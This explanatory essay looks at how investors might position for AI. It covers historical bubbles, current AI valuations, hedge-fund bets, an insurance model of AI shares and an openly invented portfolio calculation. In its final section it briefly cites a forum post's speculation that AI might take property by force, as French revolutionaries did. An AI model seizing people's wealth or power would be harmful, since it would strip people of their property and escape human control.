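Investors can be right about how important a technology will be and still lose money. British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would change the country. Railway share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845, and by 1847 railway construction was absorbing about 7% of national income. By 1850 the shares had fallen about two-thirds from their peak, and £100 invested in early 1843 was worth about £68, not counting dividends. Meanwhile the network had grown from around 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, and Britain used it for the next century.

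Internet shares followed a similar course. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, peaked at 5,048 in March 2000 and fell 78% to 1,114 by October 2002. It did not return to its old peak until 2015, by which time billions of people were online. Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, roughly tripled its yearly sales in the 25 years after the crash, but its share price did not pass its 2000 high until December 2025.

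High starting prices explain much of this. Suppose investors pay 50 times a company's yearly profit because they expect that profit to triple in ten years. It does, but growth then slows and buyers will pay only 15 times profit. The shares are now worth 45 times the original profit, so the investors have lost 10% even though their forecast was right. Competition is the other main reason, because rivals who build the same thing pass most of the benefit on to customers. British passengers got cheap travel partly because railway companies had built competing lines.

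Investors could have solved the problem by picking the winners, but few could identify them in advance. Amazon's shares fell more than 90% after the internet boom and later made patient shareholders rich, while many of its competitors went bankrupt.

The economist Carlota Perez thinks such crashes are a normal stage in technological revolutions. Luke Chen, in *AI is Going to Change Everything (Even if You Lose Money)*, summarises her view that speculators pay for the installation of a new technology, the bubble bursts, and institutions then reorganise around what is left. If AI follows this pattern, a crash in AI shares would be no evidence against the transformative view, though a boom is also little evidence for it.

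### How expensive AI shares are

By several measures, American shares are nearly as expensive as they were in 2000. In October 2025 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, traded at about 40 times its average inflation-adjusted yearly earnings over the previous decade. That ratio reached 44 just before the internet crash, and its long-run average is about 17. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion that same month.

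The case against a bubble rests on real sales. Many internet companies of 2000 had almost no revenue, whereas revenue at the leading AI companies was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026, by Todd's estimate. Nvidia makes enormous profits, and in late 2025 its shares traded at about 50 times annual earnings, compared with well over 100 times for Cisco at its peak. The largest buyers of chips also fund much of their spending with profits from other businesses.

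The case for a bubble is that much of this demand comes from companies that have not yet made a profit. Anthropic's spending commitments are about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Suppliers also finance their customers. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's customers stopped paying, both companies would suffer at the same time.

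An investor's return on an AI company depends heavily on how fast its sales grow. Suppose a company sells $68 billion a year, about Anthropic's pace in the third quarter, and investors value it at $1 trillion. If they want a return of 10% a year, it must be worth $2.6 trillion after ten years. If mature companies then sell for 20 times profit and this one keeps a quarter of its sales as profit, it needs sales of about $519 billion. That is 7.6 times the present level, or growth of 22.5% a year for a decade. The company would reach those sales in about a year at the industry's 2026 pace, but it may never reach them if AI spreads as slowly as electric motors did and rivals push prices down.

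The hypothetical price of $1 trillion is therefore cheap to those who expect AI to be transformative and absurdly high to those who see it as ordinary technology. Anyone who uses the word "bubble" has already assumed something about how fast AI will spread, so the word is less useful than it sounds.

### Portfolios built on each view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has bet on the transformative view. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, and then started a hedge fund with the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, while the S&P 500 returned about 6%. The fund's 2025 regulatory filings included options on the chipmaker Intel and shares in the data centre operator Core Scientific and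 the electricity generator Vistra. These holdings fit a belief that demand for AI will grow faster than the supply of chips and power.

Such filings list only American shares and options held on the last day of each quarter, and leave out private investments and short positions. The fund's early success is weak evidence for the forecast behind it, since a fund that buys AI suppliers will do well in any AI boom, including one that ends in a crash, as the railway boom did.

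Schrager's index fund suits the ordinary-technology view, in which growth continues and nobody knows which companies will profit. But it is more exposed to AI than it looks. In late 2025 seven large technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, so someone with $100,000 in a fund tracking that index had more than $30,000 in companies that were betting heavily on AI. The index adjusts as companies rise or fall, so the fund's owner shares in any gains from a transformation without having to predict one.

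In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, takes a third approach and treats AI stocks as insurance against the loss of wages. In his main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow 3.2-fold, while those of other companies grow 1.2-fold.

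AI shares therefore pay out most when the household has become poorer and needs the money most. With the risk aversion of 4 that Chen uses, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the loss as before. If investors see a 1% chance of such a leap each year, AI shares in the model have about twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. By this reasoning, high prices for AI shares could partly reflect fear of AI.

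AI shares provide only partial insurance. A household that earns $80,000 and loses a quarter of it would have to replace $20,000 a year. If AI shares and their dividends rose 3.2-fold, and the household spent 4% of the gain each year, it would need about $227,000 in AI shares beforehand. Few households have that much to spare. Founders and early investors also hold much of the wealth in private shares that ordinary people can't buy. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, notes that fewer companies have sold shares to the public since 2021. SpaceX and Anthropic have since done so, but early investors had already collected many of the gains.

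AI agents wrote nearly all of Chen's paper from his outline, and he says in a preface that one of its propositions is wrong as written. The error concerns when households would want to block AI development, not the basic idea of the hedge. But the paper's numbers come from assumptions he chose rather than measurements.

### An invented example with three outcomes

A calculation shows how beliefs about AI might change a portfolio. Suppose a saver has $100,000 to invest for ten years and considers three outcomes: ordinary growth, a transformation that rewards owners of capital, and a crash in AI shares. She can buy inflation-linked bonds that mature after ten years, a broad index fund, or a fund of AI shares. The returns below are invented and adjusted for inflation.

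| What $1 becomes after ten years | Ordinary growth | Transformation | AI crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Broad index | $1.60 | $2.50 | $0.70 |
| AI shares | $1.40 | $10.00 | $0.30 |

She assigns a probability to transformation and always splits the rest four to one between ordinary growth and a crash. If transformation has a 20% chance, for example, ordinary growth has a 64% chance and a crash has a 16% chance.

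She wants a high return but fears losses more than she values gains of the same size. One way to allow for this is to rank each mix by the harmonic mean of its final values, weighted by their probabilities. This is the same as assuming a risk aversion of 2, the value that Andrews and Farboodi use. A mix of 20% bonds, 70% index and 10% AI shares turns each dollar into $1.50, $2.99 or $0.76. At a 20% chance of transformation, it scores

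1 ÷ (0.64/1.50 + 0.20/2.99 + 0.16/0.76) = 1.42

so it is as good to her as a certain $142,000. Among all mixes in steps of 10%, these score highest:

| Chance of transformation | Bonds | Index | AI shares | Value after ordinary growth | Value after transformation | Value after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 0% | $152,000 | $224,000 | $80,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 70% | 10% | $150,000 | $299,000 | $76,000 |
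| 50% | 30% | 30% | 40% | $140,000 | $511,000 | $69,000 |

At a 5% chance of transformation, the investor buys no AI shares, even though they have the highest average return, $1.62 per dollar against $1.47 for the index. Much of that average comes from one unlikely outcome in which she would already be well off. She buys more AI shares as transformation becomes more likely, but even at 50% she keeps more than half her money elsewhere. She also holds more bonds at that point because she needs something safe to balance the riskier shares.

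The result depends heavily on the invented returns. If AI shares rose fivefold in a transformation instead of tenfold, the best mix at a 20% chance of transformation would include no AI shares.

Her job can matter even more than her forecast. The example has so far ignored wages. Suppose that, at the end of the ten years, her future wages will be worth $200,000, unless she loses them to AI or a crash. The chance of transformation stays at 20%.

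| What happens to her wages | Bonds | Index | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| A transformation ends them | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| An AI crash ends them | 90% | 0% | 10% |

A translator whose job AI threatens would hold mostly AI shares, for the reason Chen gives. The exact proportion matters little, since an even split between AI shares and the index scores less than 1% lower. An engineer at an AI company would hold mostly bonds, because if she held AI shares, she would lose both her job and her savings in a crash. Many AI employees do the reverse because their employers pay them partly in shares.

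The translator's 80% also depends on her wages being safe in a crash. If an AI crash caused a recession and she lost her job anyway, she would regret holding so many AI shares. And if AI destroys jobs but the profits go to companies that don't yet exist, AI shares bought today won't protect her.

### What no portfolio can insure

All these calculations assume that somebody will be alive to spend the money and that the law will still protect property. In Chen's model, a higher risk of human extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance, because nobody survives in some of the futures where the shares would otherwise have paid off.

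Owners can also lose their property while they are still alive. The forum post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* notes that French revolutionaries took noble wealth by force, and suggests that AI might do the same. It also describes a slower version, in which laws and financial rules become so complex that most owners lose their wealth through due process. Buying a different mix of shares would not protect owners in either case.

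Some kinds of property may survive better than others. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay points out that a share in a power station that supplies AI and a pile of banknotes are both "capital", but may fare very differently. The power station produces something AI needs, whereas cash is worth only what other people will accept it for. Even a share in the power station gives its owner security only as long as a court will enforce her claim.

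Governments could do more than private saving for people who own little. Chen argues that taxes and benefits usually waste part of the money they move, but that this would matter much less after a huge rise in output. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Even if half of that were wasted, the rest would equal half of today's output. Whether people received the money would depend on politics, and L Rudolf L fears that people will have less influence over governments once the economy no longer needs their work.
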